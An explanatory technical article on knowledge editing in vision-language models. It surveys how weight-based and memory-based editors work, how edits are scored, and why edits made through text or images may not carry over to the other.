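# Knowledge editing in vision-language models and whether edits carry across text and images

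## What it means to edit a fact in a vision-language model

Knowledge editing means changing how a trained model answers questions about a chosen fact without retraining it. Researchers first developed it for text-only language models. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text, so a user can name a novel and ask who wrote it, or show the model the novel's cover and ask the same question. Both questions are about the same fact, but an edit made with one form of the question does not always change the answer to the other.

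*Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates editing with a change that should make a model name William Gibson as the author of the novel *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, instead of the real author, John Fowles. The new answer is deliberately false. A model is unlikely to have learned it in training, so if the model gives that answer after the edit, the edit is probably the cause.

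Outside the laboratory, the usual motive is the reverse, to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Some training data was wrong from the start, and other facts go out of date, which *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) treats as a critical problem for models that handle images. In *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026) add safety, policy and privacy requirements as reasons for editing. Retraining a whole model to fix a handful of facts costs too much. Fine-tuning, which briefly trains the model further on only the new facts, is cheaper. But in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) warn that fine-tuning risks overfitting, where the model learns the training examples too narrowly, and catastrophic forgetting, where it loses other things it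 had learned.

Cheng and colleagues describe their paper as the first to edit vision-language models. They started with fine-tuning and four editors that other groups had built for text-only models. An editor here is a method that changes a model's answer about a chosen fact. A year later, Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024) noted in *VLKEB* that editors borrowed from text-only models don't account for how images and text interact inside the model.

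### The path from picture to answer

*MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical model into a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder, often a Vision Transformer, turns the image into a sequence of vectors $\mathbf{v} = [v_1, \dots, v_n]$, known as visual tokens. The connector maps these into the vector space that the language model uses for words. Wu and colleagues write this mapping as $\mathbf{h} = \mathrm{Proj}(\mathbf{v})$. LLaVA's connector is a projection layer or a small stack of layers, BLIP-2's is a lightweight transformer called a Q-Former, and MiniGPT-4's is a Q-Former followed by a single projection layer.

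The third part is the language backbone, an ordinary large language model. It receives the converted visual tokens joined to the vectors for the words of the question, and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_L \mid \mathbf{w}_V, \mathbf{w}_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, \mathbf{w}_V, \mathbf{w}_T)$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_V$ stands for the visual tokens and $\mathbf{w}_T$ for the question. Each new answer token $w_t$ depends on both and on the answer tokens before it. The backbone is by far the largest part of the model. In the version of LLaVA-1.5 that Huang and colleagues edited, the vision encoder has about 0.3 billion parameters and the backbone about 7 billion.

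Inside the backbone, every token has a hidden state, a vector of numbers that the model revises layer after layer. Attention brings in information from other positions, so that the hidden state at "Woman" can take in "French" and "Lieutenant's". A feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. In its simplest form it multiplies the hidden state $h$ by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back:

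$$h \leftarrow h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$$

These layers matter for editing because much of a model's factual recall seems to depend on them. In Wu and colleagues' summary of the interpretability research, attention in the shallow layers combines the scattered tokens of a name into one representation of the entity, feed-forward layers in the middle add facts associated with that entity, and deeper layers extract the one needed to answer the question. When the input is a picture, the model has to combine the visual tokens into an entity representation before it can retrieve facts about it.

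If the title and the cover produce the same representation before the feed-forward layers being edited, the edit should work for both. Otherwise, an edit that works for the title may have no effect when the model is shown the cover.

### Two steps in one question

The question "Who is the author of the book in the image?" contains two smaller questions. The first, "What is the book in the image?", depends on a binding, which is the link between a picture and the entity it shows. The second, "Who is the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*?", depends on a relational fact about that entity, made up of a subject (the novel), a relation (author) and an object (John Fowles).

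Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write a binding as $(i, e)$, for image and entity, and a relational fact as $(s, r, o)$. They join the two where the entity in the picture is the subject of the fact:

$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o)$$

What comes out on the right is "this picture, author, John Fowles", with the title gone. (A cover usually has its title printed on it, so for a book the binding may be mostly a matter of reading. A photograph of a footballer offers no such help.)

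A wrong answer can come from either step. Zhang and colleagues call a wrong binding misrecognition and a wrong relational fact misreading, and the answer alone does not show which occurred. Suppose a model mistakes the cover for that of *To Kill a Mockingbird* and answers "Harper Lee". An editor that forces the answer "John Fowles" might leave the misrecognition in place and teach the model that Fowles wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The model would then answer the question about the picture correctly but be worse than before. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of Messi that a model takes for Mac Allister. An edit that teaches the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami would pass if the only test question were which club the man in the picture plays for.

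### What each kind of edit should change

An edit to a relational fact concerns the entity, so if it makes Gibson the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, the model should give Gibson as the author however a user names or shows the novel. Zhang and colleagues state this formally as a requirement that if the binding stays the same and the object of the fact changes from $o$ to $\tilde{o}$, the model's answer to the question about the picture must also change to $\tilde{o}$.

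An edit to a binding changes what the model takes a picture to show. Suppose we want the model to identify the same cover as that of *Neuromancer*, which Gibson really did write. It should then answer questions about the picture with facts about *Neuromancer*. Its text answers about *The French Lieutenant's Woman* should stay the same, because the edit changes nothing about that novel.

| Question | Before | After the relational edit | After the binding edit |
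|---|---|---|---|
| With the cover: who is the author of the book in the image? | John Fowles | William Gibson | William Gibson |
| With the cover: what is the book in the image? | *The French Lieutenant's Woman* | *The French Lieutenant's Woman* | *Neuromancer* |
| Text only: who is the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*? | John Fowles | William Gibson | John Fowles |

After either edit, the model answers "William Gibson" when asked who wrote the book in the picture. The same answer to the text question is a success after the relational edit but damage after the binding edit. A figure for how far image edits spread into text therefore means little unless we know which kind of edit was made.

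An edit's scope is the set of inputs whose answers it should change. The two edits in the *Neuromancer* case have different scopes, but they could share one training example, consisting of the cover, the question about its author, and the answer "William Gibson". An editor can't determine from that example which scope to apply. Zhang and colleagues recognise this difficulty and add that a new answer may fit many entities (Gibson wrote more than one novel). When their benchmark edits a combined fact of the form $(i, r, o)$, they supply extra information to establish that the relational fact should change.

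Benchmarks differ in what they edit. Huang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues edit bindings, while Fang and colleagues edit relational facts. Zhang and colleagues have separate sets for bindings, relational facts, and the two combined. MMEdit, by Cheng and colleagues, predates the distinction and draws on general visual questions and captions, with corrections such as changing "ladder" to "barrier".

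### How researchers score an edit

An image edit is one whose training example contains a picture $i_e$, along with a question $x_e$ and a new answer $y_e'$. For the relational edit, these are the cover, "Who is the author of the book in the image?" and "William Gibson". A text edit has only the question and the new answer. The answer that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to picture $i$ and question $x$ is $f(i, x; \theta)$, and $\theta'$ denotes the parameters after the edit. $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the test cases, so each score is the share of test cases in which the statement is true.

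**Reliability** is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited question itself:

$$M_{\text{rel}} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{1}\{f(i_e, x_e; \theta') = y_e'\}$$

The test question is the same as the training question, and the answer should be "William Gibson". An editor can pass this test by memorising one string, which is why the other measures exist.

**Generality** tests whether the new answer survives a change in the input that leaves its meaning alone. Text generality uses a reworded question $x_r$, and image generality another picture $i_r$ of the same thing:

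$$M_{\text{gen}}^{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{1}\{f(i_e, x_r; \theta') = y_e'\} \qquad M_{\text{gen}}^{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{1}\{f(i_r, x_e; \theta') = y_e'\}$$

A test of text generality keeps the same book cover but rewords the question, for example as "Who wrote the book in the image?" A test of image generality keeps the original question but shows the cover of a different edition. After a binding edit, image generality is a stricter requirement than its name suggests. If an edit makes a model identify Messi as Ronaldo in one photograph, the model should also answer "Ronaldo" for a second photograph of Messi, so the edit has to apply to Messi's appearance and not just to the first photograph.

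The published formulas differ slightly. Cheng and colleagues compare the edited model's answer to the reworded question with its answer to the original, $f(i_e, x_e; \theta')$. Under that rule, an edit counts as general even if the model gives the same wrong answer to both questions. Huang and colleagues instead compare the answer to the reworded question with a fixed answer. Their appendix writes this fixed answer as $y_e$, the symbol for the old answer, but their problem statement requires the edited model to answer $y_e'$.

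**Locality** covers what should not move. For unrelated text questions $x_l$, and for unrelated pictures $i_l$ with their own questions, it compares answers before and after the edit:

$$M_{\text{loc}}^{\text{text}} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{1}\{f(x_l; \theta') = f(x_l; \theta)\} \qquad M_{\text{loc}}^{\text{image}} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{1}\{f(i_l, x_l; \theta') = f(i_l, x_l; \theta)\}$$

The question "Who is the author of To Kill a Mockingbird?" would test text locality. An image of the novel's cover with the question "Who is the author of the book in the image?" would test image locality. Both formulas measure only whether the model's answer stays the same after the edit, so a model that named the wrong author before the edit gets a full score if it gives the same wrong answer afterwards.

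A locality score depends heavily on how unrelated the questions are. Fang and colleagues' locality questions include "What sort of vehicle uses this item?", which shares almost nothing with an edit about an author. They judged such questions too easy and added a measure called stability, which keeps the relation and the form of the question and changes only the subject. In their example, the model is shown the *Mockingbird* cover and has to give the right author. Standard text locality uses unrelated questions, so it doesn't test the old entity, which matters particularly for binding edits. A model that starts answering "Neuromancer" when asked in plain text for the full title of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* could still score well.

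**Portability** is the share of cases in which the model uses the edited fact to answer a further question $x_p$ that depends on it, with correct answer $y_p$:

$$M_{\text{port}} = \mathbb{E}\;\mathbb{1}\{f(i_e, x_p; \theta') = y_p\}$$

Fang and colleagues ask the edited model, "Which country does the author of the book in the image belong to?" The answer should change from Fowles's country to Gibson's. No training example contains that answer, so the model has to combine the edit with something it had already learned about Gibson. Researchers count each such additional fact as a hop, and Huang and colleagues test chains of up to four hops.

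**Cross-modal transfer** means that an edit made in one input form holds when a user queries the same fact in the other. For example, after a text edit changes the author a model gives for *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, the test shows the model the book's cover and asks who wrote it. Fang and colleagues call this property transitivity, and they report the score under "reliability" even though the edited question contained no picture. They test only transfer from text to images, reasoning that text for making edits is far more plentiful. Zhang and colleagues call the property consistency and test both directions. They pair text questions with a completely black image to keep the input format constant, and they found that the choice of image did not significantly affect accuracy on those questions.

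None of these formulas defines when two answers count as equal. Cheng and colleagues score reliability and generality by exact match, which requires the whole output to agree with the target, and by token accuracy, which is the proportion of correct tokens. Answering "William Golding" instead of "William Gibson" fails exact match but gets partial credit for token accuracy, so a high token accuracy can include many edits that never produced the right name.

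## Editors that change the model's weights

Fine-tuning, Knowledge Editor, MEND and ROME all add a new fact by changing some of the model's weight matrices. The model otherwise runs as before. The four editors differ in which weights they change and in how they compute the change from a training example. The choice of weights also limits which questions an edit can affect.

### Fine-tuning one part

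Fine-tuning starts from a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the new answer a low probability:

$$L = -\log p(y_e' \mid i_e, x_e; \theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla_W L$ gives the rate at which the loss $L$ changes as each weight in a matrix $W$ increases. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite the gradient, $W \leftarrow W - \eta \nabla_W L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

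Researchers usually fine-tune one part of a vision-language model and freeze the rest. In BLIP-2, Cheng and colleagues updated either the Q-Former or the 31st decoder layer of the language backbone, which they treat as its last layer. Huang and colleagues likewise fine-tuned either the language layers or the vision module in five models.

The loss covers only the edited question, so a change that made the model answer "William Gibson" to everything would reduce it just as well. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* that fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit, even with a limit on how far the weights may move. Mixing in the original training data protects unrelated answers better, but they found that the edits still failed to generalise. It also requires keeping the whole training set available for every edit.

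### Knowledge Editor

The raw gradient is still a useful starting point, since it shows which weights affect the new answer. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, trained a second network to turn it into a better update. This network, Knowledge Editor, takes in the question, the old answer and the new answer as one string of text. A bidirectional LSTM, a type of network that processes text in both directions, compresses the string into a vector. From this vector, small networks produce the ingredients of an update for each weight matrix:

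$$\Delta W = s\,(A \odot \nabla_W L + B)$$

The matrix $A$ rescales the gradient entry by entry (written $\odot$), and $B$ shifts the result. The gate $s$ lies between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 leaves the weight matrix almost unchanged. Predicting $A$ and $B$ in full would take an enormous network, so Knowledge Editor builds each of them from two vectors. De Cao and colleagues also tried a version without the gradient, but its training converged far too slowly.

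De Cao and colleagues trained the editor on many sample edits. For each one, the edited model had to give the new answer to the question and its paraphrases, while its outputs on other inputs stayed within a set margin of the originals. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Whenever the editor changed more than 90% of the predictions successfully, they tightened the margin by multiplying it by 0.8. Earlier researchers had limited how far the weights moved, but De Cao and colleagues objected that a tiny change in the weights can produce completely different outputs for many inputs.

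Huang and colleagues applied Knowledge Editor to the last layers of the language backbone. They describe its LSTM as still receiving only text, so the image can influence the update only through the gradient. They attribute the method's poor locality partly to training without a locality constraint, but the original method's training includes one. Cheng and colleagues say that its training takes image locality into account, and they attribute its weaker results on new images to this. The two benchmarks may therefore have tested different versions of Knowledge Editor under the same name.

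### MEND

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) also trains a network to transform the gradient, but it exploits the gradient's structure. Mitchell and colleagues consider a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix, whose gradient has 100 million entries. Even a simple linear network that turned this gradient into a new update would need about two trillion parameters.

At a single token position, however, the gradient for the whole matrix is the rank-one outer product $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the vector that enters the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector that leaves it. Each entry is one number from $\delta$ times one number from $u$. MEND's network can therefore work on the 20,000 numbers in the two vectors instead of the 100 million in the matrix.

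To make an edit, MEND runs the model on the training example and stores $u$ at each token position $j$. It then computes $\delta$ by the usual backward pass. A small network $g$ takes in each pair and produces a modified pair, $(\tilde u_j, \tilde\delta_j) = g(u_j, \delta_j)$. The new weights are

$$\tilde W = W - \alpha \sum_j \tilde\delta_j \tilde u_j^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size that MEND learns for each layer. At the start of training, $g$ returns its inputs unchanged, so an untrained MEND performs a single ordinary fine-tuning step.

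The formula also shows which other questions an edit will affect. If another question sends a vector $u'$ into the layer, each term changes the output by $-\alpha\,\tilde\delta_j\,(\tilde u_j \cdot u')$. This change lies along $\tilde\delta_j$, and its size is proportional to the dot product. The edit carries over to a picture of the cover only to the extent that the picture's layer inputs line up with the vectors $\tilde u_j$.

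To train $g$, Mitchell and colleagues make a trial edit, test the edited model, and adjust $g$ to reduce a combined loss:

$$L_{\text{MEND}} = c\,\big[-\log p_{\tilde\theta}(y_e' \mid x_e')\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\,\|\,p_{\tilde\theta}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{loc}})\big)$$

The first term is the edit loss, which is low when the edited model $\tilde\theta$ gives the new answer to $x_e'$, a question equivalent to the edited one. The second is the locality loss, which is low when the model's outputs for an unrelated question $x_{\text{loc}}$ have hardly changed. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. The original model's weights stay fixed during this training, which takes less than a day on one graphics processor even for models with over 10 billion parameters.

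MEND learns how to edit from examples, so its edits depend on which examples it is trained on. If every equivalent question in the training set keeps the picture and changes only the wording, the edit loss is the same whether or not an edit also changes the answer to a text-only question that names the novel. Both Cheng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues used MEND on the last layers of the language backbone, where an edit can in principle affect text questions as well.

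### ROME: finding the layer

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a model's weights without training an editor network. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first tried to find where a text-only model recalls a fact, then computed a change to the weights in that one place. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Their search method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". In the clean run, they store every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which makes "Seattle" less likely. Then they repeat the corrupted run but restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carries information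 on which the answer depends. The recovery is the state's indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward layer at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

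### ROME: writing the fact

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix in the feed-forward formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h)$ as a memory. Its input, $k = \sigma(W_1 h)$, is the key, and its output, $v = W_2 k$, is the value. ROME changes only this matrix, in one layer, so $W$ will stand for $W_2$ from here on.

To make the model attribute *The French Lieutenant's Woman* to Gibson, ROME needs a key for the novel. It runs the title through the model after each of several short random texts and averages the keys at the title's last token to get $k_*$. Varying the preceding text makes the key less dependent on the words before the title.

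ROME next finds a value, $v_*$, that leads to the new answer. It starts with the layer's output at the last token of the title and, without yet changing any weights, adjusts that vector by gradient descent until the model completes "The author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* is" with "William Gibson". A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions for "*The French Lieutenant's Woman* is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes the book as a novel.

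Finally, ROME looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the existing memories as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ and $V$ are the existing keys and values, the problem is to minimise $\|\hat W K - V\|$ subject to $\hat W k_* = v_*$. It has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

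The numerator $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value we want and the value the layer produces now. The matrix $C = KK^\top$ describes the directions in which keys usually point. Meng and colleagues call it a covariance and estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. It makes the change smaller along directions that many other keys share. The added term is one column times one row, so the change has rank one.

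Meng and colleagues tested the method by writing false facts into GPT-2 XL. After ROME edits, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. For prompts about similar subjects, it still gave the correct answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning did worse on both measures, with 87.9% and 40.4%. ROME edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, as the tracing had suggested.

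ROME has limits even on text alone. An edit that makes Gibson the author of the novel does not add the novel to the list of books Gibson wrote, since the model stores the two directions separately. ROME also writes one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces a successor, MEMIT, that writes many together. The paper reports that ROME takes about four seconds per edit on GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters, while a trained MEND network made 10,000 updates in 98 seconds.

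### How much of an edit a different key receives

The update formula determines what happens to any other key $k$. If we simplify by taking $C$ to be the identity matrix, the layer's new output is

$$\hat W k = W k + \frac{k_* \cdot k}{k_* \cdot k_*}\,(v_* - W k_*)$$

When $k$ and $k_*$ have the same length, the fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. The following two-dimensional example illustrates this with made-up numbers.

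Suppose the layer's matrix is the identity, so that it returns every key unchanged. The key for the title of the novel is $k_* = (1, 0)$ and the value we want is $v_* = (1, 2)$. The present value is $(1, 0)$, so the edit has to add $(0, 2)$:

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the cover of the novel produces the key $k = (0.3,\ 0.954)$. It has length 1, like $k_*$, and its cosine with $k_*$ is 0.3. The edit changes the layer's output for this key from $(0.3,\ 0.954)$ to $(0.3,\ 1.554)$, a change of $(0,\ 0.6)$, which is 0.3 times the change for the title. The output for a key at right angles to $k_*$, such as $(0, 1)$, would not change.

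The later layers are nonlinear, so a model that receives 0.3 of the change may still have "John Fowles" as its most likely answer every time, instead of producing "Gibson" 30% of the time. The key's length also matters, since a key twice as long at the same angle would receive 0.6 of the change. In a real model $C$ is not the identity, so the plain cosine is only a rough guide.

A picture probably produces a different key from a name. When the question contains the title, ROME takes its key at "Woman", after attention has brought in information from the earlier words. In "Who is the author of the book in the image?", the closest equivalent is the key at "book" or "image". The hidden state there starts from a different word, and all information specific to this novel has to come from the visual tokens through attention. That information may not have arrived by the layer that ROME edits, or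 the model may represent the pictured novel differently from the named one.

The edited matrix processes every token position, including the visual tokens, so the edit would also affect a question about a picture if another position produced a key similar to $k_*$. ROME does nothing to make that likely, because it computes $k_*$ from text alone. The covariance it uses to protect other memories also comes from text, so it gives little protection to keys from pictures if they point in directions that are rare in Wikipedia.

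### Tracing and editing LLaVA

Researchers do not always repeat the causal tracing before using ROME. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, skips it and uses the default layer in an editing toolkit. This shortcut is modest for GPT-2 XL, because Meng and colleagues had already traced that model, but it would be riskier for a vision-language model if the model retrieves facts in different layers when given pictures.

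Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found signs that they do. The researchers traced LLaVA-7B and a version of the Phi-2 language model that accepts images. The original noise method failed on these models. A subject's name has only a few tokens, but LLaVA turns a picture into 576. When the researchers added noise to all 576 tokens and to the words that refer to the picture, they could not recover the answer even by restoring ten layers at once.

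They corrupt the input by changing words in the question instead of adding noise. In the clean run, LLaVA receives a picture of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?" In the corrupted run, they replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so that the question no longer depends on the picture and "Seattle" becomes unlikely. They then copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one layer or a few neighbouring layers at a time, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

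The feed-forward layers with a strong effect were layers 1 to 4 in LLaVA and layers 4 to 7 in the text-only model with the same language backbone, which was given text versions of the questions. Restoring a single layer was enough in LLaVA, whereas the text-only model needed five restored together. Basu and colleagues also tracked attention between tokens and found that information from the picture reached the words "this building" mostly in the first attention layer, and mostly from the last 36 or so visual tokens. Attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried information from those words to the end of the question, where the model begins its answer.

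This order is surprising because a model has to work out what a picture shows before it can recall anything about it, so one might expect recall to happen later for pictures than for names. Wu and colleagues' account also places factual recall in the middle layers. The tracing may have picked up something other than recall. Swapping "this building" for "Taj Mahal" changes which building the question is about, so restoring an early layer could bring back the reference to the pictured building, and the model could still recall the city in a later layer.

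Basu and colleagues then built an editor, MultEdit, for these early layers. It takes its key $k$ at the last token of "this building", with the picture in the input, and searches for a value $z_*$ that makes the right answer likely. It then chooses the new matrix $W$ to minimise

$$\|W k - z_*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2$$

where $W'$ is the matrix before the edit and $\lambda$ penalises large changes. Basu and colleagues give the solution as $W = (\lambda W' + z_* k^\top)(\lambda I + k k^\top)^{-1}$, which can be rearranged into a more familiar form:

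$$W = W' + \frac{(z_* - W' k)\,k^\top}{\lambda + \|k\|^2}$$

This is also a rank-one change, and apart from $\lambda$, which MultEdit sets to 0.01, it is ROME's update with the identity as covariance. The two-dimensional example therefore describes MultEdit almost exactly, unless the keys are very short. Because MultEdit doesn't use a covariance from real text, it relies on the general penalty on weight changes to protect other answers. De Cao and colleagues distrusted this kind of safeguard.

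It nevertheless did well in Basu and colleagues' tests. On about 450 visual questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, edits raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82, or 0.76 when the questions were reworded. Accuracy on unrelated visual questions fell by 1.5%. Results were similar for questions about obscure landmarks, at 0.83 for the original wording and 0.79 for rewordings. These probabilities are averages, not shares of successful edits, so they cannot be compared with reliability scores from other papers.

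Edits to layer 2 worked best, but edits to middle and late layers also had some success. Basu and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the same in text-only models. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact in the edited layer.

More importantly for transfer, they did not test a second picture of the same building or a text question that names it. MultEdit's key comes from the words "this building" alongside one picture. A question that names the Space Needle would produce its key at "Needle", and their results don't show how similar the two keys are.

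### What an edit in each place can reach

A text-only question has no image to encode, so it never passes through the vision encoder or the connector, and editing those weights cannot change the answer. This explains why Huang and colleagues measured text locality of 99.99% or 100% after fine-tuning the vision part of all five models. Even a poor edit to those weights would score just as high.

For the same reason, an edit to the connector can't transfer to text. If we fine-tune the connector until LLaVA names Gibson as the author of the book in the picture, the backbone still has Fowles as the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*. The connector can only alter the visual tokens the backbone receives. It might make the cover look like that of a Gibson novel, or add some signal that triggers "Gibson" without resembling any book. The connector is a reasonable place to make a binding edit,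 which should leave text answers unchanged. But it processes every picture, so an edit there can easily change answers about pictures of other things.

Zhang and colleagues' test is an exception because its text questions include a black image. The image passes through the vision encoder and connector, so an edit to either could change the answer.

The language backbone's weights are used for every answer, with or without a picture, so an edit there can affect both the text and image forms of a question, and can damage the answers to both. Cheng and colleagues found the backbone easier to edit than the vision module. On BLIP-2, MEND's reliability was 99.4% in the language module and 65.2% in the vision module. They suggest that a change to the last language layer alters the output directly, while a change to the vision module alters only the backbone's input. But editing the last layer can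 hurt transfer, because that layer works on a hidden state that may already be close to a finished answer. Such an edit could make the model replace "Fowles" with "Gibson" in answers to this kind of question without changing the information it retrieves about the novel.

An edit to an earlier feed-forward layer takes effect before the answer has formed, and later layers can use the new information in other ways. Whether the edit works for both the title and the cover depends on how closely their keys match in that layer. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues tested ROME, so their benchmarks don't show whether its edits work for both.

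## Editors that store facts outside the weights

SERAC, IKE, GRACE and WISE leave the model's original weights unchanged and store the new fact elsewhere, such as in a list of edits, the prompt, or a second copy of some of the weights. Answers to unrelated questions stay the same as long as the editor doesn't apply the fact to them. In a vision-language model, the words of a question are often not enough to determine whether the fact applies.

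### SERAC

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues proposed SERAC in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022), a year after proposing MEND. They argue that gradients are a poor basis for editing because different parts of a network may handle related questions, so the gradient for one question may contain little information about another that the edit should affect.

SERAC needs no gradients to make an edit. It stores the edited question and the new answer as text in a list, the edit memory. When a user asks a question $x$, a small network, the scope classifier, compares it with each stored edit $z$. The classifier outputs a score $g(z, x)$ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that $x$ falls within the edit's scope. SERAC takes the edit $z^*$ with the highest score and chooses between two models:

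$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If the score is below 0.5, the original model $f$ answers as it did before the edit. Otherwise, the question and the stored edit go together to the counterfactual model $h$, a separate language model that can be smaller than $f$. For question answering, Mitchell and colleagues paired a T5-large original model with a T5-small counterfactual model.

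The two added networks are trained separately on sample edits. The classifier learns to output 1 for questions inside an edit's scope and 0 for questions outside it. The counterfactual model learns only from in-scope questions, so it isn't trained to ignore an irrelevant edit.

Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on text questions with ten edits stored at once. Some questions required a little reasoning, such as answering "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" after the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". SERAC answered 91.3% of in-scope questions correctly on this harder set, compared with 51.5% for the next best method. On the hard in-scope questions, the classifier that decides whether an edit applies was right 85.5% of the time, while the counterfactual model that uses the edit to answer was right 98.7% of the time. The counterfactual model's accuracy on out-of-scope questions was at most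 12.3%, so a question sent to it by mistake will usually get a wrong answer.

### What a text-only classifier cannot separate

When Huang and colleagues applied SERAC to vision-language models, they built its scope classifier from BERT, a text-only model, so the image did not affect the scope decision.

Suppose we edit a photograph of Messi so that the model identifies him as Ronaldo. The memory now contains "Who is the person in the picture? Ronaldo". A user then asks that question about the edited photo, asks it again about a photo of Serena Williams, and finally asks a trivia question with no picture. With made-up scores, SERAC would handle them like this:

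| Picture | Text the classifier receives | Score | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi (edited) | "Who is the person in the picture?" | 0.97 | Counterfactual |
| Serena Williams (unedited) | "Who is the person in the picture?" | 0.97 | Counterfactual |
| None | "What continent is Mount Whillans found on?" | 0.01 | Original |

The classifier gives the two photographs the same score because its inputs are identical, so no threshold can separate them. The counterfactual model will probably answer "Ronaldo" both times. If we raise the threshold to 0.98, both questions go to the original model, which gets Williams right but still answers "Messi" for the photo the edit should affect.

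More training wouldn't help. If a share $q$ of the training examples with this wording are in scope, the classifier's average loss on them at score $p$ is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With equal numbers of edited and unedited photos, the best available score is 0.5 for all of them, and SERAC's rule treats 0.5 as in scope.

The trivia question is easier because its wording has almost nothing in common with the edit. SERAC sends it to the original model, whose answer cannot have changed. Huang and colleagues take their text locality questions from an unrelated trivia dataset but choose image locality questions that resemble the edits. Across the five models they tested, SERAC scored at least 99.85% on text locality and at most 4.54% on image locality.

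Identical wording can't be the whole explanation. Cheng and colleagues used a general set of picture questions not matched to the edits and still measured image locality below 8%. They point out that SERAC has no constraint on image locality. If the classifier's out-of-scope training examples are all trivia questions, it may just learn to separate trivia from questions about pictures.

A text-only classifier also limits transfer from text to images. Suppose the memory contains "Who is the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman*? William Gibson", and a user shows the model the novel's cover and asks for the author of the book in the image. The question doesn't identify the novel, so if the classifier accepts it for this cover, it will accept it for every other cover too.

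### IKE

IKE (In-Context Knowledge Editing) puts the new fact in the prompt and uses no classifier or second model. A retriever converts the fact to a vector and finds the training examples whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. These examples, known as demonstrations, show the model how to answer when the prompt contains a new fact. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, IKE orders them from least to most similar. The prompt also contains the edit, labeled "New Fact", followed by the user's question.

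IKE adds the edited fact to every question and relies on the model not to use it where it doesn't apply, but this often fails. For example, "Who is the person in the picture? Ronaldo" is false for almost every other picture. Huang and colleagues attribute IKE's low image locality to misleading text like this.

Newer models have the same difficulty. Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, edited two sizes of Qwen3-VL and one of Gemma 3 to correct the models' mistakes about cultural items such as traditional instruments and regional dishes. With IKE, the models gave the right answer to at least 96.8% of the edited questions, but IKE's locality was only 23% to 32%, with or without pictures.

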